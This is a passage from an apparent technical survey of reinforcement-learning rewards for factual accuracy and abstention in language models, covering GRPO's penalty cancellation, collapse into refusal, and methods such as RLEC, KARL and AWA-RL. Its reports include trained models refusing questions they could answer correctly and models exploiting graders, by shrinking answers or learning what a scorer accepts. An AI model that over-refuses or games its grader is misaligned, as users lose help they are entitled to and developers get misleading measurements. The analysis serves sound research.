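### One verdict for the whole answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses a binary retrieval-augmented reward that scores the whole answer at once instead of splitting it into claims. A language model compares the answer with retrieved web pages, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. This is two to four times as fast as VeriScore. Restyling an answer that is already correct also cannot raise its reward, because that answer already has the maximum.

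The trained model still made claims, even though the rule ought to favour silence. In biographies written by Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 while the number of correct ones hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after), so almost all the claims the model dropped were wrong.

| Reward for Qwen 3 (8 billion) | False claims in long answers | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
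|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| Binary | 37.5% | 53.9% |

AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge answers to general requests. The two rewards removed similar shares of false claims, but the model trained with VeriScore wrote more superficial answers. The VeriScore baseline, as described, had no relevance term, so the comparison does not show that the binary reward would beat Chen and colleagues' full formula.

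The KL penalty kept the answers informative. In a test, the model learned to write short, empty answers when the penalty's coefficient was 0.001, but not when it was 0.003. The researchers also stopped training once any general skill had dropped by more than 10%.

Wang and colleagues used an all-or-nothing reward without a KL penalty, and their model's answers shrank much more. The reward is 1 if the reference material supports every claim and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for garbled text and up to 0.2 for thin content. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 on questions about supplied documents and on open questions. The last column below is the number of claims multiplied by the share that were accurate.

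| Test | Answers without an error | Claims per answer | Accurate claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied text | 47.1% → 79.4% | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| Biographies from memory | 5.0% → 44.2% | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| LongFact (open questions on many topics) | 38.0% → 73.0% | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |

When the model worked from supplied texts, its number of accurate claims fell by almost half, even though the texts contained the facts. The biography results look better, but the trained models refused about 30% of those requests, and the scoring counts a refusal as an error-free answer, so refusals could account for most of the 44.2%. In a second training run, which ignored the model's reasoning, accurate claims per biography fell to 2.7.

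The penalty for thin content was one of three countermeasures the team tried. A language model graded richness on a three-step scale, but answers still became shorter. A second countermeasure gave a point when a judge found the new answer more informative than the original model's. This did not raise the number of claims either, perhaps because the original answers contained so many errors that the judge nearly always preferred the new ones. The third rewarded the ratio of claims in the new answer to claims in the original. Answers grew longer, but accuracy was the lowest of the three on every test.

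Replacing the all-or-nothing verdict with plain precision made little difference in their experiments. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also found similar results from training with a VeriScore reward and with the binary one. Its measure combines precision with the number of true claims, so a model cannot score well by shortening its answers. On Llama 3.1, the average rose from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward. On Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, neither reward changed the average by as much as a point. This casts some doubt on the large gains for the binary reward on the same Qwen models, although those came from different tests that ignored missing content.

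### Paying for what an answer should contain

Counting claims is a poor way to measure completeness because it treats every true claim as equally useful. Checking the answer against a list of facts it should contain is better, but someone has to write the list. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) get the list from the model itself in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*. Before training, they sample eight answers to each question from the model, check the claims against Wikipedia, and keep the important ones that are true. If an answer states six of ten listed facts correctly, contradicts one and omits three, its recall is 6/10 and its precision on the list is 6/7.

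A separate small model, trained on the same verified claims, estimates how likely each claim in the answer is to be true, including claims not on the list. The reward gives this estimate half the weight and splits the rest between recall and precision, with small additions for style and length. Preparation takes about 20 hours, but training then requires no searches, so scoring an answer takes about 2 seconds instead of 11.

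The next table shows what each part contributes for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. Recall and precision come from LongWiki, a test of long answers about Wikipedia topics. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers on LongFact.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
| Fact list only | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
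| Truth estimate only | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |
| Both | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |

The truth estimate alone caused the usual loss of detail, and the fact list alone slightly lowered precision. Using both improved precision and detail. The preference rates overstate the improvement because the untrained model had never learned to follow instructions. When the starting model had already learned to do so, precision on LongFact rose only from 0.788 to 0.808, while recall rose from 0.412 to 0.686. There, the main effect was that the model stated more of the facts it had already learned.

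The source of the list matters for hallucination. A list drawn from the policy's own answers requires only facts that the policy can produce. If the list comes from a stronger model, it may require facts the policy hasn't learned, and the policy can earn points by guessing at them.

An experiment in *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the same team as the all-or-nothing reward above, is consistent with this. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash write a checklist of required and optional points for each question. Required points earn up to 0.8, and optional points earn the remaining 0.2 only if the answer covers every required point. The paper's mixed reward gives 0.5 for an answer without unsupported sentences, up to 0.4 for coverage, and 0.1 for beating a reference answer. The results below are for Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters.

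| Reward | Answers fully supported | Checklist coverage | Claims per answer | Wins in creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| Mixed | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 29.2% |

Rewarding the checklist alone more than doubled the number of claims and cut the share of fully supported answers by more than half. Rewarding support alone damaged even creative writing, where factual support is hardly relevant. The mixed reward improved on the untrained model in every column, but its gain in support was modest. One reason may be that the first unsupported sentence lowers the reward by 0.5 points and any further ones don't lower it at all. In biographies from memory, almost no answer was fully supported under any of the rewards. The team attributes this to the model's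 lack of knowledge about the people, which their training did not address.

In *Baichuan-M3*, the weight of the hallucination penalty depends on how well the answer performs its medical task. This should make it harder for the model to gain reward by making accurate but uninformative claims.

### Confidence for each claim

A model can mark uncertain claims instead of deleting them. Wu, Liu and colleagues extended their confidence training to maths solutions, with the model giving a confidence for each step. The interface highlights every step whose confidence is below the user's threshold, because removing the step would leave a gap in the argument.

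Nobody had labelled the individual steps as right or wrong, so the training had to rely on the final result. The researchers tried two ways of combining the step confidences into one number, and applied the Brier-type reward for uniform thresholds to that number.

The first method multiplies the confidences. If a solution has ten steps, each with 80% confidence, the product is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. That is the right confidence for the result if the steps fail independently and the result is correct only when every step is. But errors tend to occur together. In the extreme case, all ten steps are right 80% of the time and all are wrong otherwise, so the result is also right 80% of the time. For the product to equal 80%, the confidence in each step must be about 98%, which is too high because each step is right only 80% of the time.

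The second uses the lowest step confidence as the confidence for the whole solution. If a solution has an 11% chance of being right, at least one step must be given 11%, whereas ten steps at 80% were enough before. This is meant to push the model to find its weakest step. It errs in the other direction when steps fail independently, because a step with an 80% chance of being right must be given 11% to account for the uncertainty in all ten. The reward for a given solution also doesn't depend on which step has the low number, so the model has to learn where to put it from the kinds of steps that occur in failed solutions.

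The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems. GPT-5 judged the individual steps and had access to the correct final answer. Calibration error and ranking have the same meanings as in the earlier tables.

| Model | Calibration error, steps | Ranking, steps | Calibration error, whole solutions | Ranking, whole solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen 3 (4 billion) | 0.456 | 0.62 | 0.632 | 0.72 |
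| Product | 0.311 | 0.74 | 0.166 | 0.88 |
| Minimum | 0.258 | 0.79 | 0.220 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.130 | 0.72 | 0.431 | 0.70 |

The minimum worked better for single steps and the product for whole solutions, as the reasoning above suggests. A model can evidently learn something about where its mistakes are from final results alone, but an average gap of 26 percentage points is still too large for a reader to take a step's confidence literally. Gemini's gap is smaller mostly because it is good at maths. About 89% of its steps were right, so high confidence on every step was roughly accurate.

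PPO's critic evaluated whole solutions very well but was no use for evaluating individual steps. It predicts the final result, so its estimate fell when the model detected a contradiction rather than at the earlier step that caused it.

The method suits maths because one result depends on all the steps. A biography has no such result, and a wrong birthplace doesn't make the list of publications wrong. An all-or-nothing verdict on the whole text would teach the model little about which claims to doubt, because nearly every text would get the same verdict. In Wang and colleagues' 2025 test, only 5% of the untrained Qwen's biographies were free of errors.

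When claims can be checked one by one, it makes more sense to train the model's stated confidence directly on the results of those checks. *Think Through Uncertainty* does this first, then rewards accuracy. It applies the accuracy reward only to the words of each claim, so that the reward doesn't disturb the confidence the model has learned to state.

Luo and colleagues label each step of the model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable instead of using a numerical score. A step counts as reliable if VeriScore finds support for a large enough share of its claims. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to remove or soften whatever came from unreliable steps, and the model learns to imitate both the labels and the rewritten answer. This supervised training uses no reward, yet it raised the average for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 from 65.6 to 69.1, where the VeriScore and binary rewards had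 made almost no difference. However, VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the test scores, so the model may have partly learned what VeriScore accepts.

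## What the training algorithm does to the reward

The earlier sections mostly covered which behaviour earns the most under a given reward, but training doesn't produce that behaviour directly. The algorithm samples a handful of answers, converts their rewards into advantages, changes the policy slightly and repeats. During this process, the size of the error penalty can stop affecting the updates, and the policy can gradually start refusing questions it would have answered correctly.

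### How GRPO loses the error penalty

GRPO can cancel the effect of the error penalty's size, because it divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight attempts at a question produce six abstentions, each with a reward of 0, and two errors, each with a reward of −λ. With λ = 1, the mean is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. With λ = 9, the mean, the standard deviation and every difference from the mean are nine times as large, so the division gives the same values as before.

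| Error penalty | Reward minus mean | After dividing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 / −0.75 | 0.58 / −1.73 |
| 9 | 2.25 / −6.75 | 0.58 / −1.73 |

The policy gets the same update whether the designer wants it to answer above 50% confidence or only above 90%.

This happens in every group with just two different rewards, as He, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. If a share ρ of the answers has the higher reward, their advantage is √((1 − ρ)/ρ) and that of the other answers is −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)), whatever the two rewards are. The penalty can affect the advantages only if the group contains right answers, errors and abstentions together. In the first section's group (one right, five wrong, two abstentions), raising λ from 1 to 9 lowers the advantage of the right answer from 2.12 to 1.44 and raises that of an abstention from 0.71 to 1.21.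 But He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training, while groups with eight equal rewards, which provide no training signal, eventually dominated.

The effect of the designer's penalty is lost most predictably when the model has almost stopped answering. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a group then contains at most one answer. In a group of eight, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. The effective penalty is therefore 1 and the effective threshold is 0.5. If the designer has set the penalty at λ = 4.5, which should give a threshold of 0.82, the algorithm encourages answers to questions with q between 0.50 and 0.82, where answering loses points on average.

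When answers to those questions become more common, the push reverses. In theory, a policy that could treat each question separately would settle at roughly one attempted answer per group, so the group size would determine how often it abstains. TruthRL does not have this problem because its designed penalty is already 1.

### Why a stated threshold had no effect

Before Wu and colleagues derived a reward from a distribution of user thresholds, they tried a more direct method. For each training problem, they drew a threshold t uniformly between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt and set the error penalty to t/(1 − t). They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with GRPO and tested it on competition maths every ten steps, up to step 60.

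The model's refusal and error rates hardly changed with the stated threshold. It refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty, and it still gave wrong answers at t = 1. Wu and colleagues concluded that drawing thresholds at random makes the optimisation too noisy for the model to learn a coherent strategy.

Dividing by the standard deviation is a more specific explanation. The penalty for an error is about 0.01 points at t = 0.01 and 99 points at t = 0.99, but in a group of six abstentions and two errors, each abstention gets an advantage of 0.58 and each error gets −1.73 at both thresholds. The model would then learn about the same caution at every threshold, which could also explain the refusals at t = 0.

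He and colleagues reproduced the failure and found almost identical abstention rates for thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Sampling 16 answers per question instead of 8 didn't help, although it roughly doubled the compute needed to generate them. Their best evidence comes from adding the division to a method that did follow the stated threshold, which made the abstention rates overlap again. This result also counts against Mohamadi and colleagues' suggestion that a single model lacks the capacity to handle many error penalties.

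### The same division distorts confidence

The training algorithm can also affect rewards for stated confidence. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forecast real events, with a proper scoring rule as the reward. All the forecasts in a group are about the same event, so they share the same outcome.

Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the sampled forecasts are close to 80%. Under the Brier score, the forecasts' rewards are about four times as spread out if the event fails to happen as if it happens. This larger spread lets the less likely outcome offset the more likely one, which keeps the forecast at 80%. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation removes the difference in spread. According to Ye and colleagues' formula, training then moves the forecasts towards 94% instead of keeping them at 80%. Once they reach 94%, the target becomes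 98%, and so on towards certainty. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation does not cause this shift.

In their experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but left the accuracy of the top forecast largely unchanged, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

Question answering differs somewhat from forecasting because one group can contain both right and wrong answers. Che and colleagues say the distortion there is on the order of one over the group size. But if all eight samples give the same answer, they share one outcome, as forecasts do, and the larger distortion may return. Che and colleagues recommend dropping the division for stated confidence too.

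Several variants of GRPO change this step. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the three algorithms as different treatments of the group's standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards groups in which it is zero. Discarding those groups doesn't restore the penalty, because the remaining groups still lose it.

Removing the division can also be risky. In *GDPO* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained to call software tools with one reward for correctness and another for format. With ordinary GRPO, 76% of its outputs had the correct format, but without the division none did. With a single correctness reward, He and colleagues saw no such harm: accuracy was 58.5% with the division and 58.2% without it. The risk seems greatest when a developer adds several rewards of different sizes.

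### How a policy collapses into refusal

A policy can also go wrong without any division. Che and colleagues describe the choice to answer as a gate. The policy answers with probability

a = 1 / (1 + exp(−v))

where v is a number the network computes from the question. Let m = q(1 + λ) − λ, the expected reward for answering, and let v₀ be the value of v before training. For a single question, training changes v at the rate

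a(1 − a) × [ m − β(v − v₀) ]

The first term in the brackets is the push from the reward, and the second is the pull of the KL penalty back toward the starting model. Both are multiplied by a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. A policy that almost never answers therefore gets almost no feedback on the reward for answering, and the KL penalty barely pulls it back.

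If every question had its own gate, this would do no lasting harm. The brackets equal zero at v = v₀ + m/β, so with a small β the policy would end up answering exactly when m is positive, as Chow's rule requires. The harm arises when questions share part of a gate. Suppose λ = 4.5, and the model has a 25% chance of being right on four fifths of the questions and a 95% chance on the rest. Answering a hard question earns −3.1 points on average, and answering an easy one earns 0.7. Weighted by how common they are, the hard questions contribute −2.5 and the easy ones 0.15. The shared part of the gate therefore moves down, which lowers the gate for the easy questions too.

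The KL penalty is far too small to prevent the model from refusing every question. If the starting model answers 88% of the time, refusing everything has a KL divergence of about 2.1. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty is 0.04 points per question, while refusing avoids an average loss of about 2 points. A KL penalty measured in the opposite direction would grow without limit as the share of questions answered approached zero, but standard RLHF doesn't use it.

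Che and colleagues prove that collapse follows from three main conditions and some technical ones that a developer can check from a run's logs. First, answering everything must lose points on average, meaning the average q is below the threshold t. Second, the questions must share a gate that reads confidence from a signal with a limited range. Third, abstaining must be an action the policy can take during training. Within the class of models they analyse, removing any one of these three conditions prevents the collapse.

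According to the theorem, the average reward starts below zero and rises towards it, with the gap shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/(training time). To a developer, this looks like steady improvement, although the model is only answering fewer questions. The model eventually recovers because the gate slowly learns to separate easy questions from hard ones, but this can take far longer than a normal training run.

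### The collapse in trained models

To test the theory, Che and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on short factual questions with λ = 4.5. To meet the first condition, they chose 80% of the questions from those the model usually got wrong and 20% from those it got right at least 90% of the time. Each response had to begin with one of two symbols, for answering or refusing, so they could read the exact probability of answering. They used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so that division can't be the cause.

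In all three runs, the median probability of answering on 500 held-out easy questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to respond, it was right 94–97% of the time throughout, so it could still produce the correct answers. In a control that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was zero and the KL penalty's gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

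They also trained a 7-billion-parameter version once. Even before training, when offered the option to abstain, this model answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. It also collapsed by step 10, and its probability of answering stayed near one in ten thousand for about 6,000 steps, so stopping after 5,000 steps would have produced a model that refused nearly everything. It recovered at some point between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The final median probability was 1.0 but the average was 0.65, so the model was still silent on many questions that it knew.

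The demonstration is convincing for its setup, but the setup is artificial. The mix was deliberately hard, the penalty was high, and the model had to choose between answering and refusing before it could reason. Che and colleagues did not test refusals in ordinary prose, and the full proof doesn't cover a standard language model in which answers and refusals share all their weights.

*KARL* (2026) supplies some evidence from less constrained training. Gao, Huang and colleagues trained a model on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, using GRPO and TruthRL's three-outcome reward. With 64 questions per batch, the model soon abstained on every question, so all rewards were equal and learning stopped. They call this the "abstention trap" and attribute it to groups containing only errors and abstentions, which are common early in training and always favour abstaining.

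TruthRL did not collapse. Che and colleagues suspect that its training questions were too easy, particularly with retrieved documents, to meet their first condition. With λ = 1, that condition requires an average q below 0.5. The published scores fit this explanation. Before training, Llama 3.1 got 48.8% of TruthRL's test questions right with documents and 43.5% wrong, which is close to break-even. On Natural Questions it got 38.7% right and 55.3% wrong, which is clearly below break-even. This comparison is an inference from test scores, and the two projects differ in other ways. Larger batches also made the accuracy drop in Gao and colleagues' runs less severe.

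### Abstaining only at deployment

The fix proposed by Che and colleagues removes the third condition. During training, the model must answer every question and report a confidence c, and its reward is the Brier score plus a bonus for being right. The system withholds low-confidence answers only in deployment, so training has no gate that could close. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to c is 2(q − c), where q is the probability that the answer is right, so it grows as the reported confidence gets further from q.

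This is RLCR's reward with a larger bonus for correctness. With RLCR's equal weights, a slightly better answer adds almost nothing to the reward at q = c = 0. Che and colleagues therefore require a correctness weight above 1 and use 2.

The training runs used the same mix that had caused the collapse. In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage at the 0.82 threshold rose from 47% to 78–81% and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The single 7-billion-parameter run reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. The model did not state its confidence in words. Instead, a small added component read it from the model's activations, and this component was the weak point at the smaller size. Before training, it would have withheld about half the answers to questions that the model got right more than 90% of the time. RLCR's results show that a model can learn to state a useful confidence in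 words, but nobody has yet repeated the collapse test with confidence stated that way.

### Keeping abstention but changing the reward

He et al. kept direct abstention and fixed the stated-threshold method that Wu et al. had abandoned. The user states a threshold t in the prompt, and the model itself either answers or abstains. Their method, RLEC (reinforcement learning with explicit confidence targets), makes three changes.

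The first is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so that a larger penalty produces a larger update. But then the penalty of 9 points at t = 0.9 can swamp what the model learns at lower thresholds. The second change is to shrink all the rewards at high thresholds:

reward if right = (1 − t)^b

reward if wrong = −t × (1 − t)^(b − 1)

Abstaining still earns 0. The expected reward for answering is (1 − t)^(b − 1) × (q − t), which is positive exactly when q is above t. Changing b therefore changes the size of the update but not the best decision. The third change is to raise b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. Each cell shows the reward for a right answer, then for a wrong one.

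| Stated threshold | Start (b = 0) | Halfway (b = 0.5) | End (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 / −0.11 | 0.95 / −0.11 | 0.90 / −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 / −1.00 | 0.71 / −0.71 | 0.50 / −0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 / −9.00 | 0.32 / −2.85 | 0.10 / −0.90 |

The schedule is a compromise between fixing b at 0 and fixing it at 1. With b fixed at 0, the model learned early to respond to the threshold, but its abstention rate swung sharply. With b fixed at 1, it never learned to distinguish the thresholds, even without the division, so dropping the division is necessary here but not sufficient. With b fixed at 0.5, the model learned only after about 400 steps, but its final scores were close to the schedule's and slightly better on some measures. The evidence for the schedule is therefore mainly its faster learning and a small gain in accuracy, based on one run of each version.

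He and colleagues trained on 15,000 maths problems and 15,000 questions from HotpotQA, some with the necessary paragraphs removed. They tested on eight benchmarks. As the threshold stated in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the 4-billion-parameter model's abstentions rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% required. Models trained with TruthRL's reward or with Wu and colleagues' original method hardly changed as the threshold rose.

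On competition maths problems, the researchers varied the threshold in steps of 0.01 up to 0.95, although the highest threshold in training was 0.90. Abstentions rose smoothly with the threshold, and accuracy among the answers generally met it. At low thresholds, the model withheld many wrong answers and almost no right ones.

The next table compares RLEC with RLCR, where an outside rule withholds every answer whose stated confidence is below a threshold t. "Shortfall" is how far accuracy on answered questions falls below t, averaged over thresholds from 0 to 0.9. "Score" gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. All figures pool the questions from the eight benchmarks.

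| Model and reward | Accuracy when it must answer | Shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, correctness only | 58.2% | 0.049 | 0.167 |
| 4 billion, RLCR | 57.4% | 0.090 | 0.235 |
| 4 billion, RLEC | 57.4% | 0.013 | 0.214 |
| 30 billion, correctness only | 64.0% | 0.045 | 0.195 |
| 30 billion, RLCR | 64.2% | 0.025 | 0.236 |
| 30 billion, RLEC | 64.1% | 0.001 | 0.261 |

The smaller RLEC model kept closer to the threshold than RLCR but scored lower, because it gave fewer useful answers. The larger RLEC model did better than RLCR on both measures. Pooling the benchmarks makes the shortfalls look smaller, though. If each benchmark counts equally, the larger model's shortfall is 0.083 with RLEC and 0.092 with RLCR, mostly because of two tests of factual recall.

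RLEC also allows finer control. The RLCR model reported confidence only in steps of 0.1, so moving the threshold from 0.82 to 0.88 would change nothing, whereas the same move can change what RLEC does. However, RLCR shows users the confidence behind each answer, while RLEC gives only an answer or a refusal.

### Do the two repairs contradict each other?

Che and colleagues advise removing abstention from training, but RLEC keeps it and does not collapse. This is a real conflict only if RLEC's training meets the theorem's conditions.

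It clearly meets the third, since abstaining is an action. Whether it meets the first depends on the average q of its training questions. He and colleagues set t to 0 for 10% of the examples and drew it uniformly between 0 and 0.9 for the rest, so the average threshold was about 0.41. Under the final reward (b = 1), answering everything loses points only if the average q is below 0.41. Under the starting reward (b = 0), the break-even point is about 0.58, because errors at high thresholds count for much more.

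The untrained model's success rate may well have started below 0.58, because the model had practised neither task and some of the HotpotQA questions lacked the evidence needed to answer them. If so, the first condition held early in training. It probably stopped holding later, because the model improved and the break-even point fell as b rose. By the end, the smaller model got 67.6% of the HotpotQA test questions right when it had to answer. Its success rate on the maths training problems is less certain, so this is only an inference.

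The second condition is also doubtful. In Che and colleagues' experiment, the model chose between answering and refusing with its first word. An RLEC model reasons first and has the threshold in its prompt, so it has much more information for deciding whether to answer. Che and colleagues note that a gate with an unlimited signal escapes the collapse. The examples with t = 0 also treat abstention as a wrong answer, so one prompt in ten gives the model no reason to refuse.

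RLEC uses no KL penalty, but this doesn't explain its success, because the penalty in the theorem fails to prevent the collapse but doesn't cause it.

RLEC's results are therefore compatible with the theorem, and they show that direct abstention can work when answering is rewarded often enough. They do not show that it would work on the mix of questions that Che and colleagues used. Training RLEC at a fixed threshold of 0.82, on questions that are mostly too hard for the model, would test this fairly.

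A developer can check the first condition before training by sampling the starting model on the training questions and comparing its success rate with the threshold. If the rate is well below the threshold, training on reported confidence is safer. If the developer does train direct abstention, the answer rate on questions the model is known to get right is a better warning sign than the average reward, which also rises during a collapse.

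### Adapting the reward for abstaining

Other repairs change the reward for abstaining according to how well the model does on each question. With GRPO, this can unexpectedly lower the advantage of right answers, as Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *TIAR*. In the group with one right answer, five errors and two abstentions, raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.67 also raises the group's mean, so the right answer's advantage falls from 2.12 to 1.54. *TIAR* instead computes the advantages with the ordinary rewards, then adjusts only those of the abstentions. This gave a small improvement over TruthRL's fixed reward, with better decisions about when to abstain on 17 of 31 test sets in a single training run.

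Gao and colleagues' KARL sets the reward for each answer according to the group of answers sampled for the same question. If any answer in the group is right, the model can evidently answer the question, so right answers get 1, and errors and abstentions get −1. If none is right, abstentions get 1 and errors get −1. To keep the model from abstaining too often, training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use a plain correctness reward, under which a group with only errors and abstentions gives no training signal. In the second, all the questions use the adaptive reward.

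The results on Natural Questions are percentages of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

| Reward | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 |
| Correctness only | 56.3 / 0.0 / 43.7 | 37.0 / 0.0 / 63.0 |
| Three-outcome, λ = 1 | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 |

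Gao and colleagues present KARL as the better balance. It prevents the extreme caution of the three-outcome reward, but it also produces more wrong answers. With Llama, it raises right answers by 7.8 points and wrong answers by 5.2, which is worthwhile if an error does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. With Qwen, it raises right answers by 14.4 points and wrong answers by 19.1, which is worthwhile only if that ratio is below about three quarters. KARL gets the higher reliability score in the paper in both cases, partly because a model that always abstains scores 0.

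The rule produces the extra errors because a single lucky guess in the group makes abstaining as bad as an error. In a group of eight where the other seven samples all attempt an answer, abstaining has the higher expected reward only when q is below about 0.2.

The first stage needs its mixture of rewards. When Gao and colleagues used the correctness reward for every question in that stage, Llama stopped abstaining and never started again in the second stage, because reinforcement learning had no abstentions left to reinforce. Jha and colleagues had the same problem with Granite.

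*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that search Wikipedia before answering. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for an error and a small fixed amount for abstaining. When training started from an ordinary chat model, an abstention reward of just 0.05 led to 99.9% refusals. In theory, that reward should cause refusals only when q is below 0.05. GRPO's division probably contributed, because in a group of errors and abstentions it makes a lead of 0.05 count as much as a lead of 1. The agent's starting skill also mattered. When the model was first fine-tuned on 5,000 examples of successful searching, even a reward of 0.20 led to only 23.9% refusals.

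Their method, AWA-RL (abstention-aware reinforcement learning), first measures how often an earlier version of the model gets each training question right. If that success rate is s, the basic reward for abstaining is

1 − s^γ

where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns 0.21 on a question with s = 0.3 and 0.02 on one with s = 0.9. The algorithm then lowers the reward if the whole batch contains more refusals than these success rates predict, and raises it if there are fewer. This correction acts directly against a slide into total refusal.

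The fine-tuned agent trained with AWA-RL, which adapts the reward, got 52.9% of questions right and 27.9% wrong at γ = 0.2, averaged over three sets of questions. With no reward for abstaining, it got 55.2% right and 43.6% wrong. With a fixed reward of 0.20, it got 48.8% right and 27.3% wrong, about 4 points fewer right answers than with AWA-RL for nearly the same share of errors. When AWA-RL started from the ordinary chat model, the model refused 24.6% of questions instead of collapsing.

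Neither KARL nor AWA-RL lets the designer read the threshold directly from the penalty. If we ignore the batch correction, AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 favours answering whenever q is above roughly 0.25. Zhang and colleagues reached this level by tuning γ for the best balance of precision and accuracy. It may suit a search assistant, but someone who needs answers to be right 90% of the time would have to tune γ again, whereas RLEC takes the 0.9 from the prompt.

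## Whether hallucination is removed or moved

KARL, AWA-RL and RLEC all reduce wrong answers partly by making the model answer fewer questions. Whether this is an improvement depends on which questions the model stops answering and how it handles questions unlike those in training. A lower error rate on the trained task isn't enough to determine either of these.

### Two ways to halve the errors

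A reward removes hallucination if the model makes fewer false claims while still answering as many questions correctly, including on kinds of question the reward never graded. It moves hallucination if the model starts refusing questions it would have answered correctly, or if its false claims shift to the ungraded kinds of question.

Suppose a developer trains a model on history questions and never grades it on law. Before training, the model gets 50 of 100 history questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 20. It gets the same results on 100 law questions. Each cell shows right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. In each of the last three rows, wrong answers in history have halved.

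| Outcome | History (graded) | Law (never graded) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 / 30 / 20 | 50 / 30 / 20 |
| Errors removed | 50 / 15 / 35 | 50 / 15 / 35 |
| Errors moved into refusals | 25 / 15 / 60 | 25 / 15 / 60 |
| Errors moved to law | 50 / 15 / 35 | 50 / 45 / 5 |

A developer who counted only the wrong answers in history could not tell these three outcomes apart. When the errors move into refusals, the 40 new refusals replace 25 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so 62.5% of the remaining answers are right, as before training. Dropping half the answers at random would be expected to give the same result. When the errors move to law, the total number of errors stays at 60. If the law results had not changed, the errors would not have moved, but the improvement would be limited to history.

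Real results usually fall between these rows. To place them, one can divide the right answers lost by the wrong answers removed and compare this ratio with the ratio for random abstention. In the TruthRL experiments, right answers from Llama without documents fell by 5.7 points and wrong ones by 42.8, a ratio of 0.13. Random abstention would have given a ratio of 0.58. Most of that change was therefore removal, at least on short factual questions like those in training.

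### The argument that errors only move

The pessimistic argument has three premises:

- A reward teaches a model few facts that it didn't already know.
- A reward reflects only what the grader checks.
- Training reinforces whatever scores well, including behaviour that the grader overlooks.

According to one argument, if a model cannot learn the answers it is missing, penalizing wrong answers can only make it refuse to answer or shift its errors to places where nobody checks.

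Reinforcement learning mostly doesn't teach a model new facts, because it can strengthen an answer only after the model has produced it. If a model has no idea when someone was born and guesses at random, a group of eight samples contains the right birthday about 2% of the time, and even then the model learns only that one birthday. In experiments by He and colleagues, models trained with three different rewards differed in accuracy by less than two points on two factual tests outside their training data.

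A reward can still bring out knowledge that a model has but doesn't reliably use. In Gao and colleagues' runs on Natural Questions, the correctness reward raised Llama's right answers by 17.6 points, mostly on questions it used to get wrong. Some of the gain may come from the model learning which form of answer the grader accepts, but a reward can clearly correct some errors.

### The hallucination tax

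The premise about grading is true of any reward by definition, but we can't infer from it how a model will behave on questions outside the training set. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested this with unanswerable questions in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They used PPO with the plain correctness reward to train four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems, all of them answerable.

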